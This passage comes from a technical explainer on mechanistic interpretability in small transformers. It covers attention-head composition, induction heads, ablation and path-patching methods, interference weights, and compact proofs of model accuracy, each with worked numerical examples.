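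The last term is value composition, in which the second-layer head moves information that the first-layer head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, each the product of the corresponding matrices in the two heads. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. The researchers speculate that larger models could combine a head for "the previous clause" with one for "the subject" in the same way.

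The other two kinds of composition don't appear in the table as separate terms. They change the attention weights a₂, so finding them requires a second expansion, this time of the scores. Write eᵢ for the embedding at position i and wᵢ for what the first-layer head writes there. The second-layer score is

s₂(i, j) = (eᵢ + wᵢ)ᵀ QK₂ (eⱼ + wⱼ)

which multiplies out to four parts:

- eᵢᵀ QK₂ eⱼ compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model.
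- wᵢᵀ QK₂ eⱼ is query composition. What the head looks for depends on something that the first layer brought to the current position.
- eᵢᵀ QK₂ wⱼ is key composition. Whether position j attracts attention depends on something that the first layer brought to j.
- wᵢᵀ QK₂ wⱼ uses the first layer's output on both sides.

Value composition changes what information a head moves, but the result still moves information from one position to another. Query and key composition change where the head moves information from, an effect that no single head with a fixed pair of tables can reproduce.

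Models with MLP layers don't multiply out into end-to-end paths like this, but we can still list the direct connections between their components. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a small model with two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first list has 15 connections, since every component takes input from all earlier ones. The count rises to 23 when queries and keys are treated as separate components and the different signals that the second attention layer passes on are listed separately. The longer list distinguishes connections that change where a head attends from those that change what it moves.

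### Building an induction head

An induction head needs only a few of these terms. If the input is "A B C A" with a special start token in front, then at the final A the head should find the earlier A and predict B.

The first-layer head attends from each position to the one before and copies that token into a separate part of the stream. The second-layer head then forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from what the first-layer head wrote. This is key composition. Let a match score 5 and everything else 0:

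| Position | Token | Copied from the position before | Score from the final A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 97.4% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.7% |

The start token has nothing before it, so at that position the first-layer head can only copy the start token itself. The second-layer head attends almost entirely to B. If its OV circuit copies, and attending only to B would add 6 to B's logit, the logit rises by about 5.8. This works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, because the head's attention depends only on whether two tokens are the same.

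The other three parts of the score have to be small enough not to interfere. If the direct comparison eᵢᵀ QK₂ eⱼ also gave identical tokens a high score, the final A would attend to itself and to the first A, and the head would predict another A. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains that key composition supplies one term of the whole expansion, and that the weight matrices have to suppress the rest for that term to dominate.

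Elhage and colleagues tested their trained two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. As predicted, the induction heads attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one. In every induction head, the eigenvalues of the key-composition term and of the OV circuit were also strongly positive, meaning that the key-composition term matches identical tokens and the OV circuit copies them. They had selected these heads for their large key composition, but a large matrix needn't have positive eigenvalues, so the selection didn't guarantee this result.

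Because of a software bug, the original diagram wrongly suggested that the induction heads composed with only one first-layer head. The corrected version shows more composition, and two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The simple mechanism is still there, but it doesn't fully describe what these heads do.

A transformer can build an induction head in a second way if its residual stream contains positions. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both designs. In the second, the first-layer head attends from the current A to the earlier A and copies that token's position. The second-layer head then uses this position in its query (query composition) to attend to the next position. The two designs can make the same prediction from the same text, so you can't tell from correct outputs which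 one a model uses.

Value composition is a poor substitute. To predict B, a virtual head has to carry information from B's position to the final A. Information only moves forward, so the route can't pass through the earlier A, which comes before B. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) derives this from the product of the two attention patterns and concludes that a virtual head can't easily use the earlier A to find the token after it.

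*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer model would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can do the task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the limit in terms of sequence length: a one-layer transformer can't do the task if its size grows more slowly than the length of the input. Both limits concern size, so a one-layer model could still handle short enough inputs.

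Two layers are also enough for longer matches. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes a model that predicts from the last k tokens instead of just the last one, with two heads in the first layer and one in the second. The first layer weights the tokens in its window by powers of three, so that different sequences give different sums. The second layer can then attend to earlier positions with the same sum.

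Fixing the attention patterns can hide much of how an induction head works. In the example, the prediction then comes through one path, from B through the second-layer head to the logit of B. The prediction depends entirely on the first-layer head, but that head isn't on the path.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Their earlier method, which froze attention, had traced this prediction to the word "Sally" in the text, but that doesn't explain why the model picked that word over the others. They therefore expanded the attention scores as well, splitting the stream at each position into interpretable features and calculating a score for every pair of features.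 The heads that mattered seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

This expansion explains the scores but not why a head didn't attend somewhere else. To find that out, Kamath and colleagues still have to inspect the other positions by hand.

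### Two heads that choose between two names

In all the examples so far, someone chose the numbers. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari trained models small enough for the same analysis. The task comes from sentences like "When John and Mary met, Mary gave the book to", which should end with "John". Adhikari reduced it to five tokens: a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model should give the answer. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John", and after "John Mary John" it is "Mary". With six names there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them.

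The models had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and a residual stream of 8 dimensions, with no MLP layer and no normalisation. A one-layer model with one head learned only that the answer was one of the two names, and gave each a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads, each half the size so that the number of parameters stayed the same, got all 60 sequences right. It had trained on all 60, so this shows that the design can represent the solution but doesn't show whether it would generalise to new sequences.

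Adhikari then split the final stream into the two heads' outputs. The first head attends about equally to the first two names, and its output points mostly along their sum. The second head's output points mostly along the right name minus the wrong one. To use invented numbers, if the first head adds 2 points to both names, and the second adds 2 to the right name and takes 2 from the wrong one, the right name totals 4 and the wrong one 0. The two roles aren't fully separate, because the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

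It is harder to explain how the second head selects the correct name. According to Adhikari, it always attends to the repeated name in third place and to the name that doesn't repeat, but this can't be true of every sequence. In a one-layer model, the final marker's attention score for "John" in first place depends only on those two tokens and their positions, as does its score for "Mary" in second place. The head must therefore divide its attention between these two positions in the same ratio after "John Mary Mary" as after "John Mary John".

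An average over many name pairs could still look the way Adhikari describes. Suppose the head's scores rank the six names in a strict order, and each name scores somewhat higher in third place than earlier. When the repeated name outranks the other, most of the attention goes to third place. Otherwise, most of it goes to the name that doesn't repeat. On average, third place and the unrepeated name each get about half the attention. The position the head attends to could then indicate which name is right. Third place would mean the lower-ranked name, and an earlier place would mean the higher-ranked one. The first head would only have to limit the choice to the two names present.

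This is a conjecture about the trained weights, but it fits another of Adhikari's results. When all six names had the same averaged embedding, the second head attended mainly to third place. Reading the 18 scores for six names in three positions from the QK table would confirm or refute the conjecture.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each, which solves the task about as well. The second head can change its target from one sequence to the next because its query and keys can contain information moved by the first head. To test which kind of composition mattered, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the second head's query, key or value input, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for queries, 93 for values and 27 for keys. Unlike the induction heads above, this model therefore relies mainly on query and value composition.

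An accuracy near zero is odd, however, because guessing between the two names would give 50%. Without the first layer's contribution to its query, the second head leads the model to a wrong answer almost every time. Subtracting that contribution also gives the head an input unlike any it had in training, and this unfamiliar input may cause part of the drop in accuracy.

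## Finding which paths matter

Path expansion lists a model's paths without ranking them. The easiest way to rank them is to sort the tables by the size of their entries, which requires no text and no further runs of the model. But an entry gives only the effect a path has at full strength, and some paths with large entries never affect a prediction. Researchers therefore rely on ablation, in which they remove a path or replace its signal and measure how the output changes. The result depends on what they remove and what they put in its place.

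### Why the size of a weight is a poor guide

Multiplying the matrices between two units gives a virtual weight, the direct effect of one unit on the other. A virtual weight has no effect while its source is inactive. If it ends at a logit, its effect on the prediction also depends on how probable that token is. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.1%, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 40%. Removing the first weight lowers 0.1% to about 0.01%, which hardly changes the prediction, while removing the second lowers 40% to 29%.

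Other paths can also cancel the effect of a large weight, as when the direct path offsets a head's mistaken boost to "keep … in bay". A small weight can be misleading too. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's weight for a token may be zero because another head already attends to that token and has the same effect.

Measures that reduce a connection to one number have similar problems. To find which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the first head's OV matrix by the matrix through which the second head reads. They divided the size of this product by the sizes of the two matrices, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. This composition score is high when the second head reads from directions that the first can write to, even if the first rarely writes there. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compares such scores with the effects of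 cutting individual connections in a two-layer model. The main connections stand out in both, but the composition scores are much noisier.

### What to put in a head's place

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over some body of text, and resampling ablation uses its output on another text picked at random.

The choice can greatly change the answer. In this invented example, "mind" is the right next word in half the texts and "bay" in the other half. The rest of the model gives both words a logit of 0 and "the" a logit of 1. The head adds 4 to the logit of whichever word is right.

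| Head's output | Right word | Wrong word | "the" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.55 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| From a random text | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | 1 | 2.07 |

Zero ablation removes everything the head does, including the general boost that puts both words ahead of "the". Mean ablation keeps that boost and removes only the information about which word is right. Resampling makes the head boost the wrong word half the time, so the loss reflects false information as well as missing information.

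*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing a component with whichever constant gives the lowest expected loss. Here the best constant is a very large boost to both words, which lowers the loss to almost 0.69, the loss from assigning each word a probability of one half. I think this method comes closest to measuring the head's information alone, but it requires an optimisation for every component.

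Zeros may also give later layers an input they never received in training. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports zero ablation of each of the 16 heads in a small four-layer model. Once the model had learned its task, zeroing any one of the four first-layer heads raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats (the unit of loss used here, in which predicting a fair coin toss gives a loss of 0.69). The paper warns that the unfamiliar input to later layers makes these figures less reliable, and it recommends averages or rescaling instead. But averages can be unfamiliar too. In the example above, the head never boosts both words by 2 on real text.

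The choice of ablation method sometimes makes little difference. *Successor Heads* (2023) found similar results with mean and resampling ablation. It studies attention heads that make a model more likely to output the next item in an ordered series, such as the days of the week.

### Whether later components may respond

Replacing a head's output in the middle of a model changes the input to all later components, which may then behave differently. The resulting change in the logits is the head's total effect. To measure only the direct effect, a researcher runs the model normally, then subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and adds the replacement there. The indirect effect is the head's effect through later components. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures the loss from direct and indirect paths separately for one head in GPT-2 Small.

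Pattern-preserving ablation uses the frozen attention patterns described earlier, so removing a head can change what later heads move but not where they attend. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that in an attention-only model, this is the same as subtracting from the logits every term that contains the head. In a model with two layers of 12 heads, each head appears in 13 of the 169 component paths, one through that head alone and 12 through that head and one in the other layer.

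*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) found that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results, but this can't hold for every circuit. In a simple induction circuit, the first-layer head only affects where the second-layer head attends. Removing the first-layer head therefore breaks the circuit if the attention patterns can change, but leaves the prediction intact if they are frozen.

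### Cutting one connection

Removing a head cuts all its connections at once, so a single measurement can combine a useful effect with a harmful one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes such a case. The researchers cut connections between first-layer and second-layer heads in two ways. In one version they held the second-layer heads' values fixed, so only the attention patterns could change. In the other they held the patterns fixed and let the values change.

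Three first-layer heads were important for computing the patterns. But when the researchers held the patterns fixed and ablated those heads, performance improved. The heads helped through key composition but apparently interfered through value composition. With values held fixed, the strongest single connection gave an accuracy of 90%.

Path patching is a general procedure for tests of this kind, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). It needs two prompts, for example "Keep that in" and "Put that in". To test the connection from one head to another, a researcher would:

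1. Run the model on both prompts and save the first head's output each time.
2. Run "Keep that in" again, but give the second head the first head's output from "Put that in". All other components still receive the first head's original output.
3. Let the second head's new output continue to the logits, and measure how far "mind" falls.

Swapping outputs between two prompts only detects information that differs between them. If a connection carries a signal that a noun phrase should follow, both prompts probably produce it, so the swap changes nothing even though the signal may be essential. A different second prompt could therefore give a different list of important connections for the same prediction.

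A single connection can also belong to several paths. With attention patterns held fixed, a connection between two heads in a two-layer model belongs to one component path. If the model has a third layer of 12 heads, a connection between heads in the first two layers belongs to 13 paths, and cutting it removes all of them.

### Removing all paths of the same length

To check whether two-head paths matter in aggregate, Elhage and colleagues developed a way to remove all paths above a given length without computing them one by one.

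Suppose a two-layer model has one head in each layer and its stream is a single number. The embedding is 1, the first head adds 2 times whatever it reads, and the second adds 3 times whatever it reads. After the first layer the stream is 1 + 2 = 3, so the second head adds 9 and the total is 12. Multiplying out (1 + 2)(1 + 3) splits that total into 1 from the direct path, 2 from the first head alone, 3 from the second head alone and 6 from the path through both.

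The procedure starts with a normal run to save the attention patterns, and all later runs use those patterns. In each later run, the researcher saves what each head computes but adds something else to the stream:

| Run | Added in place of the heads' outputs | Final stream | Heads' new outputs | Paths included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 | Direct |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 9 | Direct and one-head |
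| 4 | 2 and 9 | 12 | 2 and 9 | All |

In run 3, the second head reads 1 + 2 = 3 and computes 9, but the researcher adds the 3 saved from run 2 instead, so the path through both heads doesn't contribute its 6 until run 4. The difference in loss between runs 3 and 4 is the marginal effect of all two-head paths together. The number of runs grows only with the number of layers, even though the number of paths grows exponentially.

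In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues tested, two-head paths had a small marginal effect. Among the one-head paths, those through the second layer mattered more than those through the first. They concluded that anyone trying to understand such a model should focus on the direct path and individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

This is only weak evidence about how important the first layer is. The second-layer heads include induction heads, whose attention depends on first-layer heads through key composition. Because the procedure supplies the finished attention patterns, it counts the benefit of that composition as part of the second layer's contribution. Elhage and colleagues state explicitly that their test rules out only value composition. The test also averages over text, so it could easily miss a two-head path that matters in one sentence out of a thousand.

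### When several heads do the same work

Suppose two heads each add 4 to the logit of the right word, and the only competing word has a logit of 0. The loss is 0.0003 nats. Removing one head raises it to 0.018, and removing both raises it to 0.69. Ablating the heads one at a time and adding the two increases would give an estimate of 0.036 nats for their joint importance, about a twentieth of the true figure.

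The post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* points out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions assumes they are zero. It splits a function into its average, the separate contribution of each input, the extra contribution of each pair, and so on. In the example, nearly all the loss comes from the pair's extra contribution. Measuring all pairs is feasible in a small model, since 24 heads form 276 pairs and 169 paths form 14,196. Groups of three or more soon become too numerous to measure.

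Components that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Removing either head of an induction circuit can destroy the same prediction, so adding the effects of the two removals counts that prediction twice.

Larger models also show self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablation. If a head directly adds 2 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 1.2, changes elsewhere must have restored 0.8. Rushing (2024) measured this with resampling ablation in models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, using the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Self-repair appeared in many later layers, and its size varied from head to head.

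*Copy Suppression* describes an attention head that can partly compensate for the removal of an earlier head without containing a backup copy of the lost mechanism. It attends to earlier occurrences of the token the model is currently predicting and usually lowers that token's logit. If a researcher removes an earlier head that raised the logit, the suppressing head lowers it less, which offsets part of the loss.

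Reading direct contributions without ablating anything doesn't avoid the problem. *An adversarial example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes components that erase information only early layers use. An early head may then seem to contribute strongly to a logit, even though a later component subtracts the same amount. A one-layer attention-only model has no later heads to repair or erase anything, so a path's contribution is much easier to interpret. But two heads in that model can still do the same work, as in the example.

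*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) avoids double counting by dividing the output among the paths instead of removing them. Its method changes a baseline input into the real one in small steps and adds up each path's contribution over those steps. In an image classifier with an average image as the baseline, the summed contributions for one class differed from the total by 1.8% with 128 steps and by 0.2% with 512. Paths through attention heads contributed a large share of the output in a middle layer, while paths that bypassed the heads contributed most of it near the beginning and end of the network. The shares depend on the baseline, and a path's share may differ from the change in output caused by removing that path.

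### Scoring 331 million connections

The most detailed attempt to rank the direct connections of a language model is *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, in which Turner and colleagues at Anthropic scored those of their one-layer model with four heads and 2.9 million parameters. With the transcoder in place of the MLP layer, multiplying out the matrices gives six families of virtual weights, in which an input is one of 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions:

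| From | To | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current input | Logit | 21.0 |
| Input read by a head | Logit | 83.9 |
| Transcoder unit | Logit | 16.8 |
| Current input | Transcoder unit | 21.0 |
| Input read by a head | Transcoder unit | 83.9 |
| Pair of inputs | Attention score | 104.9 |

There are 331,350,016 virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. Each is a product of matrices that it shares with many others, so no edit to the original parameters can remove just one. The researchers have to remove it in the expanded version.

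They gave weights two scores. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to all the logits at one position, and let p be the model's probabilities there. Then

effectiveness = ½ · E[Varₚ(a)]

where E is the average over text and Varₚ is the variance of a when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight.

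For a weight w that adds to only one logit, this becomes ½w² · E[s²p(1 − p)], where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is now the probability of that one token. If s is 1, the weight of 2 in the earlier example scores 0.002 nats, and the weight of 0.5 scores 0.03, which is 15 times as much.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a researcher removes a weight, so it is positive for useful weights and negative for harmful ones. Removing the weight of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.33 if its token is right and lowers it by 0.17 if not, so the weight is helpful if the token is right more than about 34% of the time. The model gives this token a probability of 40%, so the weight would be harmful only if that were an overestimate by more than about 6 percentage points. If the model's probabilities were exactly right in every context, no weight could be harmful, and helpfulness would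 equal the KL divergence that effectiveness estimates.

Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every weight, using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes little compute for weights that end at a logit, because a simple formula gives the change in loss, but it takes much more for the rest. A single weight also usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether it is helpful or harmful overall. The researchers therefore estimated helpfulness for random samples of weights, over a billion tokens.

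A transcoder unit is off until its input passes a threshold, so a simple linear estimate assigns no effect to a weight inside the model that keeps a unit off. Turner and colleagues instead calculated each unit's activity with and without the weight. The effect of a weight that draws a head's attention to a token depends on how much that token's contribution differs from the average of what the head already reads. If all the tokens in reach would have the same effect, it doesn't matter which one the head attends to.

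### From "IN" to "E" and "utions"

When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it predicts "E" after the token "IN". Turner and colleagues first divided the logits into three parts. The direct path, which combines the token and its position, boosts "Mrs" most, attention boosts "ely" most, and the MLP layer boosts "ATION" most. "E" has the highest total because all three parts boost it fairly strongly, while each of the other candidates gets a strong boost from only one.

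In the direct path, ignoring position, the token "IN" has its largest virtual weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight worsens every prediction it affects. It is an interference weight, probably caused by thousands of tokens having to share a residual stream of 256 dimensions. If training had adjusted each virtual weight separately, there would have been no reason for this one to grow.

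The weight does little damage because other paths keep "utions" improbable, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised endings that make sense after "IN". Sorting these top weights by helpfulness gives much the same order.

The largest weights aren't always misleading. For one transcoder unit that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. But for a unit that responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, the largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

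Another unit is strongly active only at line breaks, mainly in blocks of declarations in program code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions, which reach the unit both directly and through attention, but the two contributions almost cancel. Their sum is roughly constant and supplies at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the unit. A reader who looked only at the weights might therefore wrongly conclude that the unit tracks position.

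The most effective weights into this unit are the weight from the line break itself and the negative weights from spaces and other whitespace. Attention brings in similar signals from code tokens such as "public" at line breaks and at other whitespace, but the negative weights keep the unit off at the other whitespace. Looking only at the largest positive weights would miss this, and looking at either position route alone would be misleading.

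In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. The most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Effectiveness is therefore a good way to find the most important connections. But helpful and harmful weights were mixed among the moderately effective ones, so effectiveness can't reliably identify interference.

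### How many weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had held out:

| Share removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Removing 85% of the weights therefore erases about 1.4% of that improvement, and removing the same share chosen by size erases far more. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the original parameter count, performance was much worse.

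A better score might allow more pruning, so the researchers estimated how many weights are helpful at all. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The 47.6% alone is weak evidence, because about 40% must have been negative and many values were too close to zero for their sign to be reliable. However, when they counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent were still helpful.

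Most of these weights help very little. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.43% of all weights (about 8 million) would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. These estimates add up effects measured one weight at a time, so like all such sums, they may greatly understate the loss from removing many weights together.

Turner and colleagues suspect that no other way of scoring the weights would do much better. They attribute the problem to the basis, the set of units between which they measure connections. A model can look dense in one basis and sparse in another. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end words makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin words slightly more likely. Describing this token by token takes a million helpful weights. With one unit for "end of word" and another for "start of word", the same pattern would take 2,000 links to the tokens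 and one link between the units.

I find this explanation plausible, because 2.9 million parameters can't encode tens of millions of independent associations. The original matrices are already a shorter description, but nobody has yet shown that a description can be both short and readable. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that several of their transcoder units respond to unrelated things.

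The transcoder's error also leaves part of the MLP layer's effect unexplained. At every position, the researchers calculate what the transcoder missed and add the corresponding correction to the logits. This makes the expanded model match the original, but no virtual weight accounts for the correction, and neither score covers it.

The correction could also distort the scores of weights to and from transcoder units. If a faulty weight makes the transcoder wrongly raise a token and the correction lowers it again, removing only the weight would make the prediction worse, so the weight would seem helpful. The direct weight from "IN" to "utions" doesn't have this problem, since no transcoder unit lies on its path and raising a token that never comes next can only increase the loss.

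## Checking that the listed paths explain the behaviour

Anyone with a complete list of paths can calculate a model's output for any input, but running the model gives the same output with less work. An explanation should be shorter than the list and let a reader predict what the model does on inputs nobody has tested.

Once Elhage and colleagues had listed the paths through their one-layer models, no algorithmic mystery remained, but they called what was left "a giant pile of cards". The phrase refers to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules without knowing the language. One head's expanded OV table can be computed entirely from two matrices of about 3.2 million numbers each, yet it contains nearly 400 times as many numbers as the two combined. The researchers said they didn't yet have a good way to summarise it.

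They call a model "fully understood" when a reader can look up the effect of any token. Gross and colleagues set a stricter test. They argue that someone who understands a model should be able to prove how accurate it is with far fewer calculations than it takes to run the model on every input. The explanation compresses the model well if the proof is short, and leaves out little that matters if the proven accuracy is close to the real accuracy.

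### What each path does in the largest-of-four models

Gross and colleagues applied this test to their 151 models that output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. It trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The researchers separated the effects of tokens from those of positions, which gives five tables:

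| Table | Entries | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score, by token | 64 × 64 | Larger numbers get more attention |
| Attention score, by position | 64 × 4 | Negligible |
| OV circuit, by token | 64 × 64 | Copies the number the head reads |
| OV circuit, by position | 4 × 64 | Negligible |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | Slight bias towards some answers |

The tables have 12,800 entries, more than the model has parameters, so this list isn't a compression either. The compression comes from regularities in the tables. The attention score hardly depends on the final number in the sequence, where the model gives its answer. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number being read goes up by one, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

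In the OV table, a number's own logit is on average about 22 points above the others. Numbers below about 7 sometimes raise another logit more, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs. When the researchers zeroed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### From the paths to a proof

Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with a mathematical argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. To guarantee this, Gross and colleagues set whatever their explanation leaves out to the values that would lower the model's accuracy most. They call this pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation uses zeros or averages instead.

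The brute-force proof uses no explanation and simply runs the model on every input. The next proof uses the paths. Take the input "12, 31, 50, 7". The head's output is a weighted average of what it reads, and a mixture of two bad influences can't be worse than the worse of the two alone. So the researchers check simpler sequences instead, such as "12, 12, 50, 7" and "31, 31, 50, 7". If the model gets all the simpler versions right, it must also get the original right. (The full argument is more complicated, because replacing a number also changes the attention weights.)

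This leaves combinations of only three numbers to check: the largest, the final one and one other. The amount of computation therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It loses some accuracy because, if a model gets "12, 49, 50, 7" right but "49, 49, 50, 7" wrong, the proof must count both as wrong.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it depends on knowing what each path does. For example, the direct path depends on the final number. Instead of checking every final number separately, the researchers assume the most harmful contribution any could make. This makes the result only slightly less precise because the direct path is weak. They also count a sequence as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to the largest.

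| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations | Numbers left to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column gives what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality, the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the explanation. Brute force leaves 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof leaves roughly the entries in the five tables.

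The averaging step in the last row avoids combining worst cases that cannot occur together. For example, if two tables depend on a variable y, the first might add 10 when y is 0 and nothing when y is 1, while the second does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the tables' separate minima gives 0, because the first minimum requires y to be 1 and the second requires y to be 0. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the second table's average for each y into the first table before taking the minima.

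Proofs can provide guarantees for sequences too long to test exhaustively. Running a model on every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Why shorter proofs give weaker bounds

A shorter proof checks fewer cases, so the researchers need an explanation of the model that gives them reason to believe the skipped cases don't matter. But each simplification also discards some of its real details. As a result, across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, the bounds tended to be lower when the proof used more understanding. Within one type of proof, though, the bounds were higher for models that fitted the explanation better, so this trend doesn't mean that understanding is harmful.

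The biggest obstacle is unexplained noise. In the table of attention scores, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. Replacing the table with this one pattern causes only a small error. But the table is the product of several matrices, and an even shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying them. The small errors could then reinforce each other, and the researchers have to assume they do because they don't know how the errors combine. The resulting bound on the error was useless because it was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

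A hundred errors of 0.1 with random signs usually add up to about 1, positive or negative, but they can reach 10 if all the signs match. Gross and colleagues suspect that networks often have no short explanation for why such errors stay small. They suggest that future work could estimate the typical case instead of the worst one, although an estimate would not be a guarantee.

Their proofs have two other gaps. The researchers didn't find a way to verify with little computation that the OV circuit copies, so even their shortest proofs multiply out the circuit's full table. The proofs also treat the weights as exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, and the researchers left the effect of rounding to future work.

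### Adding an MLP layer

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to one-layer transformers with an MLP layer. The models add two numbers between 0 and 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. The researchers fixed the attention weights at one half for each number, so the MLP layer is the only nonlinear part.

Earlier work had found most of the algorithm. The model places the numbers a and b on a circle at angles ka and kb, where k is one of a few frequencies. It averages the two points, which gives a point at angle k(a + b)/2. The MLP layer then doubles this angle, and the output matrix compares the doubled angle with the angle of each possible answer c. But researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running the layer on all inputs, so nobody knew how the layer did it.

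Yip and colleagues found that the hidden units together approximate an integral, the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ. Each of the 512 hidden units has its own φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

If the units' angles are spread evenly enough, the rectangles approximate the area well whatever a, b and c are. The researchers can therefore put an upper bound on the error by examining the 512 units, without checking all 3,481 pairs of inputs. In their main model, they proved that the error of the layer's nonlinear part was at most 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%. They count any bound below 100% as informative, which is generous because even a naive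 bound gives 85%. The result covers only the error of this approximation and doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy for the whole model.

While testing the explanation, Yip and colleagues found that the accepted account was incomplete. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and the signal almost vanishes. Such pairs should then have much weaker logits, but a formula without this weakening fitted the logits better (R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86). This is because most hidden units also carry a smaller signal at twice their main frequency, which supports the right answer when the main signal is weak.

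### Using proofs to compare explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations of the same networks. These networks were simpler than transformers, with one hidden layer. They take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 possible input pairs.

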